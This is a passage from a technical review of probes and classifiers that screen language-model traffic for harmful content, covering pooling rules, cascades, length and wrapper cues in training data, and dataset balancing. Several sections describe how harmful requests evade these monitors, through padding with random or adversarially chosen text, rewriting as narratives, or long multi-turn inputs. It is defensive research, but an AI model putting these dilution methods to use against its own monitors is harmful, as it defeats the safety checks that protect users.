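A cascade passes inputs that a probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the selected probe or Flash alone. A cascade could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. But the error bars overlap considerably, and the researchers drew the curves by trying many thresholds on the test data, which may make the best points look slightly better than they are.

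The language models also missed attacks in long inputs. When given the whole input and asked for a verdict, Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42%, and the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.41%. They flagged less than 1% of the long harmless inputs. So a developer can't assume that the second stage of a cascade will correct the first stage's errors on long inputs.

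A cascade also can't correct the probe's miss if the input never reaches the language model. A probe that averages over a million tokens would give most long attacks about the same low score as harmless code, so the system would pass them without running the language model. The pooling rule therefore still matters in a cascade, even though the probe no longer decides every case.

McKenzie and colleagues built a similar system for a different task, detecting high-stakes conversations. They used a language model to score the inputs whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. Here too, the combination often did better than either part alone, which suggests that the probe and the language model make different mistakes.

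Google DeepMind has since deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment. The selected probe still missed 42.46% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as narratives, compared with 8.58% of the short attacks in their plain form. A better pooling rule can keep evidence from being averaged away, but it can't help when no part of the text gets a high score.

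### When a new threshold is enough

Mean pooling lowers the score of a padded request, but a lower score causes a miss only if it falls below the threshold. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested whether moving the threshold would solve the problem. They used a linear probe on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The probe reads the average activation over the prompt, and because it is linear, this is equivalent to averaging the token scores.

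With the threshold at a score of zero, or a probability of 50%, the probe still worked when two harmless sentences were added. It flagged 81% of the harmful prompts with four added sentences, 30% with six and 6% with eight. The typical score of a harmful prompt had fallen from 7.86 to −3.8, but harmless prompts typically scored −23.7, so the two groups were still far apart. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore lowered the threshold to about −18, which gave a false positive rate of 1%. The probe then flagged every harmful prompt, even with 256 added sentences.

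This result needs one more control, which is to score the added sentences without the harmful request. As harmless text accumulates, the average approaches the score of the added text, which here was near zero, well above the new threshold. If those sentences get the same score on their own, the probe would also flag a long harmless text made up of them. But they may score that high only because they follow a harmful request and the model's running state still contains traces of it. The 1% false positive rate doesn't show which explanation is right, because it seems to come from short harmless prompts.

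Recalibration also stops working when inputs are long enough. In the invented example, 20 harmful tokens among 900,000 harmless ones raise the mean score by only 0.0002. The means of two harmless documents would normally differ by far more than that, so no threshold on the mean could separate attacks from harmless inputs at the lengths used in the Gemini study.

### Weighting tokens by their own harm scores

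Bosco and Srinivasan's other remedy is a harm-weighted pool, which uses each token's own score to set its weight:

harm-weighted score = [sum of exp(τ · *s*(*j*)) · *s*(*j*)] / [sum of exp(τ · *s*(*j*))]

This is the attention-weighted formula with *a*(*j*) = τ · *s*(*j*), so the probe has no separate weights to learn. When τ is zero, all tokens have equal weight and the result is the mean. As τ grows, the result approaches the maximum. McKenzie and colleagues had already tested this type of rule, which they call a softmax probe.

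In the invented example with τ = 1, each harmful token has about 22,000 times the weight of a harmless one, and the score reaches zero only after about 1.8 million harmless tokens. With τ = 0.1, each harmful token has only 2.7 times the weight, and the score reaches zero after about 220 harmless tokens. In the experiment, the harm-weighted score stayed at 57 with up to 256 added sentences, far above its threshold of 6.

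Bosco and Srinivasan describe this pool as unaffected by dilution "by construction". This is approximately true when all harmless tokens have low scores, but less so when some score highly by chance. Suppose again that harmless scores vary around −2 with a standard deviation of 2, and that τ is 1. The harm-weighted score of a long harmless text then settles at about +2. An input containing the harmful request scores about 5 with 60,000 harmless tokens and 2.3 with a million, so enough padding does make it hard to distinguish from harmless text. However, the harm-weighted score of harmless text stops rising with length, while the maximum keeps rising. The harm-weighted pool therefore produces fewer false alarms than the maximum but is less resistant to padding.

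Nobody has compared the two rules on inputs as long as those in the Gemini study. The experiment on Falcon-Mamba measured how well the pool keeps detecting harmful prompts as they get longer. A developer would also need to know how often the pool flags harmless inputs of the same length, because the maximum did badly on those.

### Random padding and chosen padding

Harmless text can help harmful prompts evade a classifier more effectively if someone selects it for that purpose. Bosco and Srinivasan used an automated search to find added text that lowered the mean score as far as possible. With the threshold at zero, the mean-pooled probe flagged all the original harmful prompts and none of the altered ones. The typical score fell from 7.8 to −7.7. The harm-weighted pool and the maximum still flagged every altered prompt, and so did the mean with its recalibrated threshold. A second search,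 aimed at the harm-weighted pool, failed to get any prompt past it. These tests only added text after the request, and in a model that processes text from left to right, later text can't change the scores of earlier tokens.

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) shows a similar contrast for a very different detector, built to protect AI assistants that read and send email. The detector combines a word-frequency classifier, hand-written rules, separate classifiers for the stages of an attack, and a check on whether an email asks for an action the user didn't request. A final linear classifier weighs these signals and produces one risk score.

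When Hashmi and colleagues padded the attacks with random harmless emails, recall did not fall. Padding them with the harmless emails that the system scored as least risky had only a modest effect. But recall fell when they padded the attacks with words that had strongly negative weights in the classifier, even when the padding was only as long as the attack. They don't report the size of any of these effects.

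Spam filters also added up word weights, and good-word attacks on them showed the same pattern. A test with random padding can therefore make such a classifier look safer than it is. By contrast, the mean probe in the Gemini study failed on code that nobody had selected to lower its score.

Combining different kinds of evidence may make a classifier rely less on some surface cues. In another test on 500 attacks, the researchers replaced three strings specific to one benchmark, including a target email address. Recall fell from 82.4% to 55.4% for a version that used only text and rules, but only from 92.8% to 91.6% for a version that also used the attack stages and the check against the user's request, because these added signals depend less on particular strings. The second version was still vulnerable to padding with chosen words.

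### Risk that can only rise

A monitor that checks a response while the language model is still writing it has to combine scores as they arrive. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, estimate a risk *q*(*i*) for each new token and combine these risks with the formula

*R*(*t*) = 1 − [1 − *q*(1)] · [1 − *q*(2)] · … · [1 − *q*(*t*)]

The system can stop the response when *R* crosses a threshold, such as 0.5. The formula for *R* is the same one that gave a 63% chance of a false alarm over 1,000 windows. *R* can never fall, so even small risks add up. If every token of a harmless response had a risk of 0.05%, *R* would be about 0.1 after 200 tokens and 0.5 after about 1,390. To avoid flagging long responses, the detector has to learn to assign harmless tokens extremely low risks.

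Garg and colleagues compared TRACE with an earlier detector, Kelp, on responses from three language models and two datasets, WildGuard and S-Eval. Kelp uses the highest token score so far while a response is being generated, but only the last token's score once the response is finished. Switching from the last token's score to the running maximum raised Kelp's false positive rate in all six combinations of model and dataset, for example from 2.6% to 7.5% for Qwen3-8B on WildGuard. F1 fell in five of the six. TRACE, whose detector learns to keep the accumulated risk low on harmless responses, had a false positive rate of 4.5% in the same Qwen3-8B test.

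To examine the effect of length, Garg and colleagues sorted the harmful and harmless responses separately by length and divided each set into fifths. They chose thresholds that kept the false positive rate on validation data at or below 5%. That gave 30 comparisons between the two detectors:

| Measure | TRACE better | Equal | Kelp better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on harmful responses | 24 | 2 | 4 |
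| False positive rate on harmless responses | 11 | 11 | 8 |

On S-Eval, most of the false alarms from both detectors came from the longest fifth of the harmless responses. If a detector flags 5% of all harmless responses and more than half of those are in the longest fifth, it flags more than 12.5% of the responses in that fifth. Such a detector would interrupt people who ask for long answers far more often than its overall false positive rate implies. On WildGuard, the results varied less regularly with length.

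Both detectors use scores that can only rise, which would produce this pattern, but the content of the responses could also explain it. The three language models refused 50% to 85% of the S-Eval prompts whose original responses were harmless. Refusals are usually short and easy to recognise as harmless, so the longest harmless responses are more likely to be real answers about sensitive topics, which are hard negatives. On WildGuard, the models refused only 23% to 31% of such prompts, so length and content may be less closely linked there. Testing harmless responses with similar content but different lengths would separate the two explanations.

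### When the whole text matters

Rules based on the maximum work best when a short passage is enough to justify the verdict. A short passage was not enough in the main experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, who looked for conversations in which an AI's answer could have serious consequences. They compared six pooling rules on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. Attention weights, the softmax rule and the plain mean performed best, with only small differences between them. The maximum and rolling windows came close on just one medical dataset, perhaps because particular words there indicate high stakes.

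McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the other three rules did better because they use every token, and whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on its full text. A detector that inspects windows separately can miss an intent that is clear only from several windows together.

But the number of turns in a conversation doesn't determine which rule is best. On the multi-turn attacks in the Gemini study, the mean probe missed 63.32%, the attention-weighted probe 35.91% and the selected rolling-window probe 26.25%. Those conversations begin innocently but become explicitly malicious, so a single late passage may be enough to identify them. The moving-average probe missed only 5.41%, but it also flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security, so it was poor at distinguishing them from attacks.

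The best rule can vary even between similar tasks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested the detection of environmental, social and governance issues in text as three separate tasks. Using the last token worked best for the environmental task, while using the maximum worked best for the social and governance tasks.

The rule for combining scores also has to suit the way the probe was trained. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) trained probes on the last token of each text, then used them to score every token and kept the maximum. This was worse than scoring only the last token in every comparison. The paper notes that a probe trained on all the tokens might have done better. That is consistent with the Gemini results, where the probe that used the maximum in both training and testing raised far fewer false alarms on long inputs than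 the one that used it only in testing. A developer who changes the rule for an existing probe should therefore expect to retrain the probe and choose a new threshold, using harmless inputs as long as those it will process in use.

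## Which training data creates these cues, and which removes them?

A classifier learns a spurious cue when some feature of the text is more common under one label than under the other. This imbalance is usually an unintended result of how developers collect, generate or label their examples, and choosing better examples can remove some of it. Measuring how much requires changing the data while keeping the model the same, which few published experiments do.

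### How ordinary choices create a cue

Harmful and harmless training examples often come from different collections, and refusals often come from a safety-trained model while harmful answers come from one without safety training. In both cases, a classifier can do well by recognising where a text came from.

Synthetic data is another source of cues. A language model that receives the same instructions thousands of times tends to produce prompts with similar openings, lengths and tone. If the developer uses one template for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones, the classifier can learn to tell the templates apart.

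To limit repetition, *AprielGuard* generated its unsafe text with Mixtral-8x7B and several in-house models without safety training, using settings that make the output more varied. It then discarded any new example that was too close to an existing one in meaning or wording. This filter removes near copies, but it won't catch the small trace that a template can leave in thousands of otherwise different prompts. If other models wrote the safe text, their style could also reveal the label.

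### Labels that depend on missing text

Sometimes the labels are the problem. *GLiGuard*, which introduces a small guard model trained on WildGuard's data, examines some of the model's errors on five sets of prompts. Many of the prompts labeled unsafe that the model missed in Aegis 2.0 were short fragments of conversation, such as a question about whether someone is doing well today. The annotators had judged the whole conversation, but the classifier received only the fragment.

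These fragments only lowered a test score for GLiGuard, but a guard trained on them could learn to treat uninformative text as harmful. Cross-entropy is lowest when the score for an uninformative text equals the share of such texts labeled "harmful". If 60% of the empty fragments in a dataset have that label, the best score for each is 0.6, and at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags every short message with no particular content. Several guard models have trained on Aegis 2.0, but none of these studies measures whether the dataset's fragments had this effect.

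Harmful prompts can also be mislabeled as safe, as with one that asks for help finding a hit man. GLiGuard's developers don't say how many errors of each kind they found, so the share of bad labels is unknown. They also had an interest in blaming the labels for their model's mistakes, but it is hard to dispute that the fragments were mislabeled.

A similar problem arises within a single conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that monitors Anthropic's Claude models as they write. The probe gives a score after every token, but each exchange in its training data has only one label. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 for that paragraph.

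Their solution is to give each position *t* its own weight in the loss:

weight(*t*) = exp(*z*(*t*)/τ) / [sum over all positions of exp(*z*/τ)]

Here *z*(*t*) is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ is 1. In an invented example, an exchange labelled harmful has 100 positions in a harmless opening that score −4 and 20 later positions that score +4. With equal weights, the opening would get 83% of the total weight. With these weights, it gets about 0.2%, so training barely penalises the probe for correctly scoring the opening as harmless. In an exchange labelled harmless, a single position that scores +4 among 119 that score −4 would get 96% of the weight, so training still penalises the probe heavily for a false alarm.

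Cunningham and colleagues tested probes with and without the weighting and the averaging on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks. Each change reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it most.

Changing the loss function can't fix the Aegis 2.0 fragments, because the rest of the conversation is missing. The developer has to include it or relabel each fragment by itself. Anthropic did something similar to including it when it replaced a classifier that read responses alone with one that reads them together with the prompt. In tests with paid attackers, the older system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries and the newer one had two in 226,000, about half the rate. Cunningham and colleagues reused their existing input classifier without any special training, so new data can't explain the improvement. But that classifier was also larger than the old output classifier,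 so size may explain some of the improvement, and two failures are too few for a precise comparison.

### Balancing length

A developer can remove a known cue by adding examples until the cue is equally common under both labels. The training data from the earlier example had 800 short and 200 long harmful prompts, and the reverse for harmless ones. Adding 600 long harmful and 600 short harmless prompts makes length independent of the label:

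| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, original | 800 | 200 |
| Harmless, original | 200 | 800 |
| Harmful, balanced | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless, balanced | 800 | 800 |

The length factor falls from 4 to 1 for short prompts and rises from 1/4 to 1 for long ones. A request whose content gives odds of 8 to 1 now scores 89% at either length. A classifier that used only length would get 50% of these examples right instead of 80%.

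The four groups don't have to be the same size. If 30% of the harmful prompts and 30% of the harmless ones are long, being long doesn't predict the label, even with 20 times as many harmless prompts. But two length groups are usually too coarse. If the long harmful prompts average 500 words and the long harmless ones 5,000, length still predicts the label within the long group. Schoch and Ji found a bias even when the classes differed by only a few words, so a developer should probably balance over many narrow ranges of length.

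Deleting examples would also balance the data, but it would leave only 200 in each group and discard 60% of the total. Giving the rare groups four times the weight keeps every example, but the 200 long harmful prompts must then represent all those the classifier will encounter. In Fomin's experiments, reweighting did not improve performance on new datasets.

The best-controlled test of balancing training data comes from toxicity detection. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a detector trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements, such as a man saying he is gay. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, about 58% of those containing "gay" were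 toxic. Toxic comments also tended to be shorter than other comments.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected identity terms. They assumed the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found 99.5% were. For each term, they added enough passages in each length range to lower the share of toxic examples to the average for the whole dataset. By the same estimate, the word "gay" alone would account for about 3,200 of the 4,620.

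If all the new passages had been long, "gay" would still have predicted toxicity in short comments, and the classifier might have learned that pattern. Dixon and colleagues call balancing by length "especially important" because their network was sensitive to length. They don't report a version without this balancing, so how much it contributed is unknown.

The study included a control that many later studies lack, a model trained with 4,620 randomly chosen article passages. All three models used the same network, and the AUCs are averages over ten training runs.

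| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, sentences with identity terms |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| With balanced passages | 0.959 | 0.960 |

On the sentences with identity terms, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 4.8% to 4.0% with the balanced passages and rose to 5.4% with the random ones. The improvement is small, but it must come from the choice of passages, because the amount of added text was about the same. Performance on ordinary comments barely dropped.

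The test sentences came from templates, and the published examples are about a dozen words at most, so the result is little evidence about longer comments. Two years later, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a large test set of real comments in which crowd workers had marked references to identity.

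Dixon and colleagues also show that AUC can miss a cue when it is calculated separately within each group. In their simulated example, a detector gives higher scores to every comment containing one particular word, whether toxic or not. Within each of three groups of comments, the AUC is 0.93, but when the groups are combined, it drops to 0.79. To find out which group is responsible, they mix each group with an equally large sample of all the comments and calculate the AUC again, which gives 0.79 for the affected group and 0.84 for the other two. A developer could do the same calculation with groups of short and long prompts to check whether balancing has removed a length cue.

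### Filler in both classes

The easiest way to get the 600 long harmful prompts is to pad short ones with Wikipedia text. The counts would then look balanced, but Wikipedia text would appear in 600 of the 1,600 harmful examples and in none of the harmless ones. The classifier could learn to treat encyclopaedic prose as a sign of harm, and then raise a false alarm when a student pastes in an article and asks for a summary. Lowd and Meek took this risk with their spam filters when they padded the spam but not the legitimate email.

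To avoid this, the developer can replace 600 of the long harmless prompts with short harmless requests, padded in the same way:

| | Short | Long, natural | Long, padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| Harmless | 800 | 200 | 600 |

When harmful and harmless examples are padded in the same way, neither length nor filler predicts the label. The padded harmless examples also need to contain a request. If they were plain articles, only the harmful examples would change subject abruptly, and the classifier could learn to detect that change. The requests should also appear in the same mix of positions in both classes, because prompt-injection defences have learned to treat a late instruction as an attack.

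Chen and colleagues put the same kind of filler around harmful and harmless samples in their long test inputs. The case for doing the same in training data comes mostly from the arithmetic above and from experience with spam filters.

### Wrappers around harmless requests

Jailbreaks often put a request inside a wrapper, such as a role-play story or a claim of special permission. If every wrapped prompt in the training data is harmful, the wrapper alone is enough to predict the label. WildJailbreak, a dataset of more than 262,000 prompts with responses, addresses this with four kinds of prompt:

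| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A dangerous request, stated directly | An ordinary request, stated directly |
| Adversarial | A dangerous request in a jailbreak wrapper | An ordinary request in a jailbreak wrapper |

The adversarial harmless prompts break the link between wrapper and harm. The plain harmful prompts also matter, because without them a classifier could treat the absence of a wrapper as a sign of safety.

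Having all four kinds doesn't mean that they are balanced. *AprielGuard* uses the same four-part scheme for its own training data and publishes the counts:

| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Not adversarial | 59,224 | 175,442 |
| Adversarial | 71,972 | 21,076 |

About 55% of the unsafe examples are adversarial, compared with 11% of the safe ones. By the calculation used for length, an adversarial wrapper multiplies the odds that an example is unsafe by about 5. To bring that factor down to 1, the dataset would need roughly 213,000 safe adversarial examples, ten times as many as it has.

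A factor of 5 is far weaker than the refusal cue in GR-Train, where a refusal lowered the odds of a harmful label by a factor of about 158. AprielGuard also gives separate verdicts on harm and on attacks, so what it learns about wrappers can affect the attack verdict instead of the harm verdict. Part of the imbalance may be realistic, since people who use jailbreak wrappers usually want something the model would otherwise refuse. The developers didn't train a version with different proportions, so the effect of the remaining imbalance hasn't been measured.

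The training labels for *GLiGuard* never identify a safe prompt as adversarial. GPT-4.1 named the jailbreak strategy in each unsafe prompt, while every safe prompt automatically got the label "benign", even if it was worded like a jailbreak. In the error analysis, GLiGuard flagged a harmless request for marketing advice that began with a standard override phrase.

The developers also tested a rule that treats any prompt with a detected jailbreak strategy as unsafe. They left it out because adding it to their final rules lowered F1 on the OpenAI Moderation benchmark from 69.0% to 66.9%, and average F1 over five benchmarks from 87.7% to 87.3%. Equating a jailbreak wrapper with harm therefore made classification worse, though this tests only the rule and not the labels behind it.

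### Hard negatives and counterfactual pairs

Balancing works on the dataset as a whole, whereas a counterfactual pair is built from a single example. The developer changes either the cue or the harm in the text and keeps the rest as close to the original as possible.

A simple classifier shows why this helps. Suppose its score is

score = *a* · harm + *b* · length

where harm and length are each 0 or 1. In an unmatched pair, the harmful prompt is short and the harmless one is long. Their scores differ by *a* − *b*, so the classifier can separate them by making *b* negative. In a matched pair, both prompts are long and only one is harmful. Their scores differ by *a*, whatever the value of *b*, so the length weight can't contribute. The only way to tell the two prompts apart is to learn harm.

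Pairs of texts that differ only in the cue are useful for testing whether a classifier relies on it. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and the same sentence with "straight" as non-toxic. Garg and colleagues measure how much a prediction changes when the identity term changes. One of their remedies, called blindness, hides the identity terms from the classifier. This works for a short list of words, but a developer can't hide a text's length this way, because so many other features reveal it.

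Hard negatives are a looser version of the same idea, since they don't have to match any particular harmful prompt. XSTest combines its hard negatives with a set of contrasting unsafe prompts. It is a test set, so a developer who trains on it can no longer use it to measure false alarms.

Annotators are also most likely to mislabel hard negatives that are close to the boundary. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) recommends checking that the "benign" prompts from automated attack generation stay away from the boundary, because otherwise the data becomes noisy. A hard negative should be an example that a classifier relying on superficial cues would flag but a careful person would judge harmless.

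### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The guard models that Sharma and colleagues describe learn mostly from synthetic data. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of content categories that the classifier should block or allow. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes prompts for each category, along with harmful and harmless responses. Because one model writes both kinds of response, a classifier can't separate them by their author's style.

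Another model removes accidental refusals. Without this step, some refusals would probably end up among the harmful examples, because the generator was supposed to produce harmful output. Sharma and colleagues call the filtering crucial, but say they haven't tested all their advice in controlled experiments.

The allowed-content list for the chemical-weapons classifier contains several kinds of hard negative. Some entries are ordinary chemistry, such as the properties of cleaning products. Others are harmful but unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. The classifier has to let them pass, so it can't rely on a general impression of wrongdoing. A third group seems to reuse words from the harmful categories in innocent senses. The harmful list mentions purification, scaling up production and release systems, and the allowed list includes purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural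 production and developing release systems for a computer program.

Sharma and colleagues compare classifiers at a fixed false positive rate, and they report that the classifiers became less robust without the list of allowed content. Hard negatives mainly prevent false alarms, but removing them can also cause missed attacks, because a classifier that raises more false alarms needs a higher threshold to stay within the fixed rate, and with a higher threshold it misses more attacks.

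To add variety, developers translate and paraphrase examples, change the system prompt, and apply jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. As with filler, these changes need to appear in both classes. The training data for Anthropic's prototype included altered examples of both, so neither a translation nor a jailbreak wrapper should reveal the label by itself. AprielGuard's training data also included typing errors and character substitutions. If only the unsafe text contained them, the classifier would learn to treat a typing error as a sign of harm.

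The Anthropic data could still create a cue, because the developers add large pools of ordinary prompts and responses that are all harmless and come from other sources, including outside contractors. A classifier might learn to recognise these pools. The synthetic harmless examples reduce this risk, because the classifier also has to separate them from harmful text from the same generator.

Sharma and colleagues ran three experiments, changing one factor in each. They trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, then trained one model on different amounts of data, and finally varied the number of alteration techniques while using a quarter of the training tokens. Recall at a fixed false positive rate generally rose as each factor increased. The last experiment is the most relevant because the model and the amount of data stayed the same, so greater variety in the examples improved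 recall by itself. The experiment doesn't show which techniques helped or which cues they removed.

The improvement over time was much larger, but harder to interpret. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version covering a similar range of weapons refused about 1.7% and also let fewer attacks through. Sharma and colleagues had made several changes between the two versions: they expanded the list of allowed content, used more alteration techniques, chose new thresholds and switched to a smaller model. They had set the prototype's thresholds to prioritize robustness, which probably explains much of the 44%.

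The 2026 system uses the same kind of synthetic data. Cunningham and colleagues found that training its probe on more than about a quarter of the data brought no improvement. This may be because a linear probe has far fewer parameters to adjust than a fine-tuned language model. Replacing yes-or-no labels with another classifier's graded scores also made little difference.

The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did, although all were trained on the same kind of data and had the same false positive rate on ordinary conversations. Classifiers can therefore differ in how well they use good hard negatives. The data determines which cues can predict the label, but the model also affects which of those cues the classifier learns. Cunningham and colleagues suggest adding training data closer to real traffic and synthetic examples that target the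 boundary between harmful and harmless.

### Long reference examples in kNNGuard

Ronchetti studied kNNGuard, a detector that needs no training, which makes it easy to change only the examples. The detector stores 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts as references. For a new prompt, it takes a language model's activations at the last token, finds the 13 most similar references, and takes a vote of their labels, giving closer references more weight. It repeats this at nine layers and combines the results.

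With short references of at most 256 tokens, the AUC averaged 0.742 on short prompts but only 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. Ronchetti then changed the references and the way the detector reads long prompts. These are the averages for two models with about 4 billion parameters each:

| References (per class) | Where the detector reads the prompt | AUC, long prompts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
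| 50 short | Last token | 0.554 | 0.501–0.601 |
| 25 short, 25 long | Last token | 0.672 | 0.622–0.720 |
| 50 long | Last token | 0.722 | 0.673–0.765 |
| 50 long | Every 256 tokens, average of the two highest scores | 0.828 | 0.790–0.861 |

Replacing the short references with long ones raised the AUC by 0.168, and pooling readings from several points in the prompt added another 0.106. By this count, about three-fifths of the gain came from the longer references and two-fifths from pooling. However, Ronchetti tested pooling only after changing the references, and the split might have been different if pooling had been tested first.

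The original failure occurred because long prompts produced activations unlike any of the references. The references were all short in both classes, so this was not the usual length cue, where length predicts the label. A developer therefore needs training data that covers the full range of prompt lengths, as well as a balance of lengths across the classes.

The gain from long references may not be due to length alone. kNNGuard has a second part that compares text embeddings and uses only the first 256 tokens of any prompt. That part's AUC on long prompts also rose with long references, from 0.785 to 0.894. Length could still have contributed, because some of the short references may have been much shorter than 256 tokens. But long prompts in this dataset probably also differ from short ones in style and purpose, and long references would match them better on those too.

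Pooling several readings may help simply because each one is another chance to pick up the same evidence. Ronchetti attributes the gain to unsafe passages that a single reading dilutes, but these prompts show signs of harm from beginning to end, so they contain little harmless text to dilute those passages.

Mixing short and long references lowered the complete detector's AUC on short prompts from 0.810 to 0.791 with one model and from 0.746 to 0.700 with the other. This happened because the system rescales activations using the average of all its references. Keeping two separate sets and choosing between them by the prompt's length avoided the drop. Length then determines which references the detector uses, but is not itself treated as evidence for or against the prompt.

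The method worked less well on another task, detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. For inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, the mixed references raised the AUC from 0.710 to 0.853, but the long ones lowered it to 0.649. All the long references had more than 512 tokens, so many of these inputs were shorter than any of them. The long references also came from different source datasets than the short ones, which could have caused part of the drop.

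### What balancing misses

A developer can balance only the cues they know about. Llorente-Saguer removed the final full stops from AdvBench after noticing them, but nobody has a complete list of such differences. Even known cues soon produce too many combinations to balance. Ten cues with two values each combine in 1,024 ways, and each combination would have to appear under both labels, making 2,048 groups. The roughly 3,200 examples used for most of the Gemini probes would provide fewer than two per group on average.

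Balancing each cue separately is cheaper, but it can leave a combination that predicts the label. In this example, each of the four groups contains 400 prompts:

| | Plain text | Bulleted list |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Harmful | Harmless |
| Long | Harmless | Harmful |

Each class has equal numbers of short and long prompts, and equal numbers of bulleted and unbulleted ones, so neither length nor bulleting alone predicts the label. Together, they predict it for every prompt. A linear classifier given only these two features can't use the combination, but a neural network can.

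Removing one cue can strengthen another. If the 600 added long harmful prompts are all role-play jailbreaks, the developer has replaced a length cue with a role-play cue. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, found a related effect in a classifier that predicts people's occupations. Standard methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings could make the classifier more biased, because the remaining gender information was less noisy and so easier to use. A fairly small change to the methods reduced the bias while keeping accuracy high. It's therefore worth measuring other cues again after removing one, including those that had seemed harmless.

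Finally, balancing discards information that may be useful. In the length example, the classifier that used length caught a short harmful request that one ignoring length would have narrowly missed. If harmful requests are mostly short in practice, and stay that way, the balanced classifier will do slightly worse on them. In return, padding can't mislead it through length alone. This tradeoff makes more sense when attackers can choose the length of their prompts than when every input has a fixed format.
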